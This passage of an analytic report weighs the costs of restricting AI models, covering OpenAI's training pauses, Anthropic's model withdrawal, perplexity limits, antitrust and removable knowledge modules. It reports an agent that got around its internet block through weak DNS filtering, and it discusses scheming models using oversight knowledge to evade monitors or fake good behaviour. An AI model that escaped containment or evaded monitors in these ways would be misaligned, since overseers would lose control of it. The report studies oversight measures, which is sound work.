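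OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. When it announced this, its largest planned training run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Astra was an upcoming model that might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy. Jobs for safety and alignment research were the first to move into the new, more secure environments.

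OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify them. It said that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job.

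Monitoring may well cost more than the pause did. If the monitored work takes up half of OpenAI's research computing (an invented share), monitoring adds 10% to the annual computing bill, while two weeks of complete idleness would waste about 4% of it. A developer that restricts its internal models should therefore budget for permanent monitoring as well as the delay.

The second pause began with a smaller escape. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, an agent working on an information search on 20 September got around the block on its internet access. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its newest models, but left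 ChatGPT and its service for outside programmers running. It also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, and it planned a new run with more alignment measures.

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. Training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, in environments cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The internet block is still in force.

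Training offline also removes one way for a model to learn about its situation. Carlsmith expected models to become situationally aware by default, partly because they would have live internet access. But OpenAI made the rule to contain its agents, and it hasn't reported whether the rule has left them knowing less about themselves or made them worse at using live websites.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. The two pauses add up to 25 days, so even if all research had stopped, the delay would have been less than a month. Within weeks of the August announcement, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra. The pause hadn't visibly hurt OpenAI's position, although nobody outside the company knows what its largest training run would have produced if it had started on time.

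OpenAI held its annual event for developers on 29 September, during the second pause. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the new products, including a personal assistant, as intended to make AI more persistent and independent. The company was therefore restricting its research while selling customers more of two of the abilities this proposal would withhold. We would expect this if companies find restrictions on their internal work easier to accept than restrictions on their products.

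Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. 北京商报 reports that the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freezing the settings of some training environments and pausing nonessential training. If those engineers stayed for three months, the company gave up about 38 engineer-years of product work.

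### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline until 1 July. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models could find them too.

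Economists call an event like this a natural experiment. A developer usually decides when to restrict a product, often when it expects to lose little by it, but here the government chose the date. No published figures show what customers did during those 19 days or whether they came back, though the company's total revenue puts some limits on the answer.

The missing days fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion. That is about $127 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If the two models would have earned a fifth of that, and half of their customers' spending moved to older Claude models, Anthropic lost about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. A loss of that size would be hard to see in a quarter when revenue grew 144%. The figures therefore rule out a collapse in revenue, but not a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

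The experiment is also a poor match for the proposal. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only that month, so few customers could have built their work around it. Taking away memory that an office has used for a year would probably annoy people more. But the models disappeared completely and without warning, while most of the restrictions discussed so far would leave a usable product.

An earlier dispute offers better evidence of how quickly a large customer can leave. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March after a clash over military use of Claude. By mid-June, Roytburg reports, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. If the work left at a steady proportional rate over three months, half of it had gone in less than two. Contracts and habits therefore don't necessarily keep a determined customer for a year. But the Pentagon was carrying out its own order,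 so this doesn't show how many customers would leave because an agent stops after an hour. The department also decided never to depend on a single supplier again, so lifting a restriction may not bring all of the business back.

### Why some lasted longer

| Restriction | Would users notice? | Did an incident prompt it? | Legally binding? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's five-turn limit | Yes | Yes | No | 4 days, then raised in steps |
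| ChatGPT text watermark | Yes | No | No | Never released |
| Limited release of Mythos | Yes, if left out | No | No | About two months until Fable 5 went on general sale |
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Yes | No | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Yes | No | 11 days |
| OpenAI's offline training | No | Yes | No | Since 1 October |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | A reported flaw | Yes | 19 days |

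The clearest difference between the voluntary restrictions that lasted and those that didn't is that ordinary users were less likely to notice the ones that lasted. An incident can prompt a company to impose a restriction, but it isn't enough to keep a visible one in place. Bing's limit followed an embarrassing incident, yet Microsoft began to loosen it within days. OpenAI's pauses were short partly because the company could name a fix that would end them. A developer that withholds memory "until alignment improves" has no such fix to name.

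The government's order was the only visible restriction that stayed fully in place against the company's wishes, and the government also decided when to end it. Legal force can therefore keep an unpopular restriction in place, but it doesn't ensure that the restriction is sensible or lasts as long as the safety work needs.

Seven cases are too few to separate these causes. Each pause was hidden from users, short and prompted by an incident, so any of these three features could explain why it held. Companies also choose which pauses to announce. Still, a long, voluntary limit on a product's memory or running time would have none of these features, and nothing here suggests that a single company would keep it for long.

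### A limit for the whole industry

If rivals accepted the same restriction, none would lose customers to the others by keeping it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose a restriction of this kind. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal has two principles. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

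OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested how to measure progress towards a limit. Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It comes from the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

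**perplexity = e^loss**

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2.0. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

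Companies can't yet compare these numbers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem. But each company would still test its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict.

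In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief highlights two models from his figures, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, because OpenAI trained o1 much further after pretraining.

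Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's perplexity is also little better than GPT-4's, though it came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would therefore hardly have slowed OpenAI in that time. He still thinks the measure is useful for tracking one company's progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Among open models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about half as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would move staff and computing power into training that the limit didn't cover.

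Agents learn to carry out long tasks through reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to train more on the tasks that Carlsmith wants to keep short, while memory and knowledge of training remained unrestricted. A shared limit on the length of training tasks would be closer to Carlsmith's proposal, but no company has offered one.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord. They promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Altman has suggested using those meetings to consider perplexity limits. The accord creates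 no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu reports.

### For and against slowing down together

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls deliberate slowing "capability restraint". The case for it is that making AI safe takes time, even if AI does most of the work. A company that slows down alone while ahead, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead, has only as much time as its lead allows. It can instead drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone, but the companies still racing would keep creating the same risk. Only collective restraint avoids both problems.

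Carlsmith also thinks people are too quick to assume that a rival will cheat. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, your country has reason to rush too, because its winning would be safer and would give it more say over what follows. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

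To see how strong that second reason is, give extinction a value of 0, a future led by your country 1, and one led by the rival *v*. If going slowly leads to a future halfway between the two, holding back together is better than rushing alone when

**0.9 × (1 + v) / 2 > 0.5**

This is true if *v* is more than one ninth. So even a country that values its rival's future at only a fifth of its own should still hold back, as long as it trusts the rival to do the same. The result depends on the three risks, which Carlsmith chose for illustration. Someone who puts the risk from rushing at 5% would see no reason for anyone to slow down.

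Restraint could also do harm. An international body strong enough to enforce it might gain dangerous power over AI, and democracies that slowed down might give an advantage to authoritarian states. Badly designed rules could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could build up during a pause and arrive all at once afterwards, before society had adapted. Withholding a single ability carries a smaller version of this last risk. If a developer withheld memory for two years and then enabled it, a much stronger model would suddenly have it, and nobody would have learned from watching weaker models use it.

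Carlsmith favours a serious effort to make restraint possible but doesn't want it to replace technical safety work. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreement. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees asked the US government in July to help design a slowdown. But when Trump spoke about AI risks after meeting China's president in September, he said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

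### The antitrust problem

American law treats an agreement between competitors far more strictly than the same decision made by each of them separately. If OpenAI announced a one-hour limit for its agents and Anthropic decided on its own to copy it, the legal risk to both companies would be fairly low. If they promised each other to adopt the limit, customers could argue that they had conspired to sell them a worse product.

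Chatbot subscribers already made a similar argument in court when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

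The lawsuit may fail, since saying the same thing in public isn't necessarily an agreement. But agreeing not to sell memory would be much harder to defend than agreeing on how to test whether models recognise evaluations, because only the memory agreement would take away something customers pay for. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that laboratories could adopt individually. That may help legally, but no company could then hold another to its promise. A law that imposed the limit on everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem and make the limit enforceable.

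### What an outsider could check

Companies could trust a shared restriction more if outsiders could check it, and some restrictions are much easier to check than others.

| Restriction | What a customer can test | What an evaluator inside the company can test | How a developer or customer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stop after an hour | Time a long job | Records of every run, including the staff's own | Start a new session automatically |
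| Training uses only short tasks | Almost nothing | The training settings and the tasks | Let rewards carry over from one task to the next |
| No memory between sessions | Mention an invented fact and ask about it later | What the software stores and gives the model | Keep notes in the customer's own files |
| Instructions leave out how monitoring works | Very little | The instructions | Put the details in other text the model sees |
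| Pretraining leaves out text about AI | Ask the model questions | The training text and the weights | Supply the knowledge in later training |

A limit on **running time** is the easiest restriction to check in a product. A rival can buy an account, start a two-hour job and see whether it stops. The rule has to state whether automatic restarts count, and the rival can check for those too. Rivals can't test a company's internal research agents this way because they can't buy access to them.

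Testing for **memory** takes more attempts because a product may recall something only occasionally. If it used an earlier session in 5% of conversations, a tester would need 59 conversations for a 95% chance of catching it. Software could still run these overnight. The test can't show whether the company has kept the conversations and plans to use them later.

**Ignorance** is the hardest to check. Questioning a model can prove that it knows something but can't prove that it doesn't, because the developer may have trained it to decline such questions, or the model may be hiding its knowledge. An evaluator could instead search the training data for forbidden text. If the filter had missed one document in 100,000, the evaluator would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Companies guard their training data closely, so few would allow this.

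An evaluator with access to the weights could train the model a little on the missing subject and see how fast it improves. Judging by the filtered biology models, a model that already had the knowledge would probably improve much faster than one that had never seen it. But nobody has shown that this test works for what a model knows about its own situation, some of which it can infer from the conversation.

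Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which would help with every row of the table. The Rupture Brief contrasts this suggestion with OpenAI's silence on the subject. The auditors promised in the White House accord could do some of the same work if companies let them see records of internal runs, but they would have to test the restrictions as well as read the rules. OpenAI had already tightened its controls on internet access when its agent got out through the DNS filter in September, so an auditor who had read only the company's policy would have found nothing wrong.

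## Which restrictions cost least

Leaving details of monitoring out of a model's instructions costs a developer almost nothing, while giving up autonomous work could cost it a large part of its revenue. The table compares ten restrictions for a developer that sells both a chat assistant and agents. It shows each loss as a share of the products' value to customers, after customers have found what substitutes they can.

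| Restriction | Likely loss | Strength of evidence | Substitutes | Could one developer keep it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out deployment details the task doesn't need | About 0% | Weak, inferred from tests of project files | A plain rule, such as "ask before deleting files" | Yes |
| Store only notes that users can read and edit | 0–0.5% | Moderate, since popular products already come close | Hardly needed | Yes |
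| Filter out text on oversight methods | Under 0.5% | Weak, since researchers have tested only other filters | Pasting in the missing document | Yes |
| No memory shared between agents | 0–2% | Weak | Shared notes that a person approves | Probably |
| Check in with a person every few hours | 0.5–3%, rising as agents improve | Weak, from usage records | Pauses the agent makes anyway | If it has a lead |
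| Filter out all AI research | 1–3% of sales, plus slower research | Moderate for general ability, none for machine-learning work | A fuller model for some users | Unlikely |
| No memory at all | 2–10% | Strong for the jobs affected, weak for how common they are | Pasting in old conversations | For some months |
| Stop every run after 30 minutes | 1–9% at first, then more | Weak, from usage records | Splitting jobs | Not for long |
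| No autonomous work | 20% or more | Moderate, from revenue figures | Advice that people carry out | No |
| Hide tools or the date | From a small gain to nearly all of a job's value | Strong for tools, none for the date | Tool search, calendar software | Only where the job doesn't need them |

The percentages are judgements, because no developer has published how much of its revenue depends on each restricted ability. Experiments show only what happens to a job when an agent lacks a tool or a fact from last week. The two ends of the ranking are fairly certain, since Claude Code alone brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026, and nobody has found a customer who would pay for a description of how the developer monitors its agents.

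The order of the middle rows could easily change. A company that runs hundreds of agents might lose more from a ban on shared notes than from check-ins. The filter on all AI research would move close to the bottom for a developer that relies on its own models to design the next ones, because slower research would hurt it more than lost sales. Hiding tools is in the last row because its rank depends on which tools are hidden. Agents work better when the hidden tools are ones they don't need, but they often fail otherwise.

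### What a cheap restriction still has to achieve

Even a restriction that takes away little of a product's value is wasteful if it gives no protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one restriction loses 0.5% of a product's value and makes hidden sabotage 1% less likely to succeed, while another loses 4% and makes sabotage 40% less likely to succeed. The second gives five times as much protection for each point of value lost, so a developer with enough of a lead should prefer it.

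| Restriction | What it must achieve |
|---|---|
| Leave out deployment details | The agent can't work them out from its surroundings or its overseers' reactions |
| Notes that users can read | Somebody finds a dangerous note before the agent acts on it |
| Filter on oversight methods | The model is worse at evading monitors, even after later training and with a browser |
| No shared memory | Agents have no other way to pass notes, such as a customer's files |
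| Check-ins | Reviewers notice serious problems and don't just click "continue" |
| Filter on all AI research | It protects much more than the filter on oversight methods |
| No memory at all | The model doesn't simply reach the same harmful plan again in each session |
| 30-minute stop | Software doesn't restart the agent automatically |
| No autonomous work | People judge the advice before they follow it |
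| Hide tools or the date | The agent can't reach the tool or find the date another way |

Developers can test several of these restrictions. They could plant notes about how to avoid monitoring and count how many the reviewers find, or ask filtered and unfiltered models to get a harmless but forbidden action past a monitor. Testing matters most for the filters, because one filter's results may not hold for another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a filter that had no effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and points out that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered.

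### Restricting only where the ability isn't needed

An agent that answers questions about train times doesn't need notes about each traveller or three hours to work alone. Withholding both doesn't make it less useful, even if the same restrictions would make a coding agent much less useful. Telling the two kinds of job apart is difficult, and Anthropic's limits on its Fable models show how much a developer can gain by doing it better.

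When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and pass risky ones to an older model. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The company set them cautiously, so most biology requests went to the older model, though all the classifiers together redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later, a more carefully drawn boundary reduced the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85%.

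In cybersecurity, Anthropic narrowed the restriction itself. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the September model may look for flaws in software but still may not write programs that exploit them. Partly as a result, users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. In the loss formula, a 60% cut in the share of use affected reduces a 2% loss to 0.8%, if the cases still restricted are no more valuable than the ones Anthropic now allows.

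Anthropic also sells the same model with looser safeguards, as Mythos, to organisations it has vetted. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both current versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted use of its models for cybersecurity, and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, describes the same plan for Astra. So a customer who dislikes the restriction can't avoid it by switching between the two companies.

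Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives a rare direct measurement of how much a restriction lowers performance. Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards probably explain most of the gap, which is about 8% of the Mythos score. The gap is larger than the share of sessions the safeguards interrupt would suggest, perhaps because security work makes up more of the test than of most customers' work.

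But Fable's classifiers guard against misuse by people, and its weights still contain everything that Mythos knows. A scheming model behind such a classifier would still have its knowledge of oversight. Offering two versions this way therefore works better for restricting memory and running time, which software around the model controls, than for restricting self-knowledge.

A developer could limit runs to an hour for most customers and allow eight hours for those that prove they check the results. Suppose the one-hour limit causes a 4% loss, and a small group of customers accounts for three quarters of it. Exempting them reduces the loss to 1%, but it also exempts most of the long runs the limit was meant to control. The developer needs safeguards in return, such as a person on duty overnight or records an auditor can read. These safeguards matter more because Anthropic admits that its automated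 tests of behaviour are less informative about very long jobs and groups of agents.

### Knowledge that a developer can remove

Training on filtered data produces one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge. A developer would have to train two models to sell one version that knows about oversight and another that doesn't. Filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when an earlier filter for dangerous biology was set to catch nearly all dangerous text, only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous.

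Knowledge localization offers a way round both problems. The developer trains the model so that what it learns about a subject collects in a small set of weights, which the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the basic technique. During training, a mask blocks the usual adjustments in some parts of the model, depending on the text. Shilov and colleagues use it like this to remove biology:

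1. They reserve a small share of the weights in each layer of the model for biology.
2. When a text carries the label "biology", training adjusts only the reserved weights.
3. When a text is known to be about something else, they switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. When a text has no reliable label, training adjusts everything as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

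They tried this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Their model was worse at biology than filtered models that were equally good at general subjects. It also kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than a model trained with a strict filter, which removed those subjects along with biology. But it needed about 5–6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general level. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject, as many as with the strict filter and seven times as many as with a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

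The method also works when some labels are missing. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove a model's Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. The reserved weights had already specialised in Spanish, so they also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories. This would help when a classifier misses passing remarks about oversight.

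*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its main model had 800 million parameters and a removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Since the developer can keep or delete each module, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 chip-hours for one 6.9-billion-parameter model, so filtering would take 320,000 chip-hours at that size, compared with about 20,000 for the modular method if it worked as well there.

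Each model's score on a subject is the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to predict that subject's text equally well. A score of 1 means no loss, and a lower score on a removed subject means better removal. Scores on general text stayed close to 1, and deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. When half of the labels were missing, removed subjects scored 0.60 with deletion and 0.85 with filtering.

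A model that scores 0.60 still predicts text on the forbidden subject as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. The gap between models with and without a module widened as Roland and colleagues went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model without its oversight module might therefore predict text about oversight better than a small model that has one.

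The method is also far from ready for use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used it in any product and may never do so. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not what they can do. Some abilities may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate from it. Anyone can restore the missing facts by including them in a request, and a model that kept learning after release might work them out again.

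For self-knowledge, the biggest open question is what happens in post-training, which Roland and colleagues didn't test. If the developer leaves the oversight module in place during post-training, the model could use the knowledge in it to fake good behaviour. If the developer takes the module out and adds it back later, it may no longer fit the rest of the model. Until someone tries both, localization is only a promising way to reduce the downsides of withholding self-knowledge.

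A simpler method is to train a model on filtered text and then teach it the missing subject through a small add-on called an adapter. This resembles Millidge's plan to teach alignment research only to a model that has already proved safe. Adapters did about as well as modules in the main experiment, though using several at once made results worse. If a restriction should be permanent, developers could make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data while repeatedly pushing it away from predicting medical text correctly. At a billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model in medicine as a model that had only been filtered. That would be useful for weights that anyone can download, but a mistake for a restriction that the developer hopes to lift next year.

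Access to the fuller version should also be decided differently for self-knowledge. Vetting users makes sense for knowledge of viruses, because the danger comes mainly from the user. Knowledge of oversight is dangerous because a scheming model could use it, even if the customer is trustworthy. The fuller version should therefore go to safety researchers who run it in a closed environment and need it to criticise their tests, while everyone else gets the version without the module.

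### When restrictions interact

Mythos 5 spent over a week on a genomics project with little human help, according to Anthropic. If a developer stopped such an agent every 30 minutes, the project would need at least 335 handovers. With stored notes, the project might still succeed, but a person spending five minutes on each handover would need about 28 hours in total. Without notes, the agent would start from nothing every session and the project would fail. The loss from withholding both memory and long sessions is therefore greater than the sum of the losses from withholding each alone.

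Two restrictions together can also remove less value than the sum of what each removes alone. If week-long projects make up 3% of a product's value and fail under either restriction, imposing both removes 3%, not 6%.

Both losses may be larger for better models. When Anthropic's researchers had models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, notes stored in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Anthropic also reports that Fable's advantage over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. One game and a company's own description are weak evidence, but they suggest that limits on notes and long jobs remove much of what makes a new model better than the last one. If so, tests on an older model would underestimate how much both restrictions reduce a newer model's performance.

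Restrictions can also protect more together than separately. Filtering out information about oversight methods does little if one agent reads about them on the web and saves a summary that a thousand other agents load. A ban on shared notes would keep that summary with one agent. The two restrictions take different things away from customers, so customers should lose no more from having both than the sum of what they would lose from each alone.

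A developer can't test all 1,024 combinations of ten restrictions, but it can test the full package, then retest it ten times, leaving out a different restriction each time. Those eleven tests show how much value the developer would recover by dropping any one restriction from the package.

### A developer with three products

This example uses an invented developer, Halden, and invented numbers. Halden earns 50% of its revenue from a chat assistant, 40% from a coding agent and 10% from an agent that answers emails for other companies' customer-service departments. It is considering a strict package that would prevent all its products from keeping notes between sessions and limit every run to one hour, after which a person has to start a new session. It applies the loss formula to each product.

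| Product | Restriction | Share of use affected | Value lost | Share recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | No notes | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |
| Coding agent | No notes | 20% | 50% | 80% | 2% |
| Coding agent | One-hour limit | 25% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Customer-service agent | No notes | 40% | 75% | 80% | 6% |

The time limit doesn't affect the other two products, whose jobs take minutes. If the coding agent's sessions could pass on notes, customers would recover 60% of the value lost to the time limit by splitting jobs, leaving a loss of only 4%. Without notes they recover 20%, and the coding agent's total loss is 10% instead of 6%. The customer-service agent depends most on past conversations, but its clients can recover most of the loss by supplying each customer's record from their own databases.

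The average loss across the company is 0.5 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.1 × 6% = 6.6%. Halden should compare each product with that product's rivals instead of comparing this average with its lead, because programmers who buy the coding agent don't care how good the chat assistant is.

Halden also prepares a milder package. The chat assistant keeps its notes, but they are separate for each project and users can read them. The coding agent keeps its notes in the customer's files and checks in after every four hours of active work. The customer-service agents keep notes but can't share them. Halden estimates losses of 0.5%, 1% and 2% respectively, for a company average of 0.85%.

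To turn a loss into months, Halden needs to know how much more customers value a model for each month that it is newer. If that is a share *g*, the restricted product matches an unrestricted one that is

**log(1 / (1 − loss)) / log(1 + g)**

months older. With *g* at 2%, the coding agent's 10% loss is worth 5.3 months. Halden knows *g* less well than any other input, so it tries three values.

| Product and lead | Package | Loss | Delay if *g* is 1% | Delay if *g* is 2% | Delay if *g* is 4% |
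|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant, 1.5 months ahead | Strict | 4% | 4.1 months | 2.1 months | 1.0 month |
| | Mild | 0.5% | 0.5 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 months |
| Coding agent, 3 months ahead | Strict | 10% | 10.6 months | 5.3 months | 2.7 months |
| | Mild | 1% | 1.0 month | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| Customer-service agent, 4 months ahead | Strict | 6% | 6.2 months | 3.1 months | 1.6 months |
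| | Mild | 2% | 2.0 months | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

The mild package keeps all three products ahead of their rivals at every value of *g*. The strict package does so only if *g* is 4%. At 2%, only the customer-service agent stays ahead, and at 1% none do. Halden could measure *g* by leaving a random group of customers on last season's model for a month and comparing their usage and spending with other customers'. A few thousand customers might be enough to show whether the strict package would keep the products ahead.

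Halden might also mix the two, deleting the customer-service agent's notes and using the mild rules for the other products. At 2%, it would still be almost a month ahead in customer service. Mixing makes sense if those notes worry it most, for example because the agent reads emails from strangers who might plant false instructions.

The mild package would leave Halden with some of its lead, but Halden still has to find out whether the package works. It could plant 50 notes that describe how to avoid monitoring in test accounts, and count how many the people reading them report. If they report two, letting people read the notes provides almost no protection, and Halden would do better to give up some of its remaining lead for paid reviewers or more frequent check-ins. It should repeat the calculation whenever a rival releases a new model. If the coding agent's lead disappeared overnight, the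 mild package would leave it half a month behind at a *g* of 2%, and the strict package would leave it more than five months behind.
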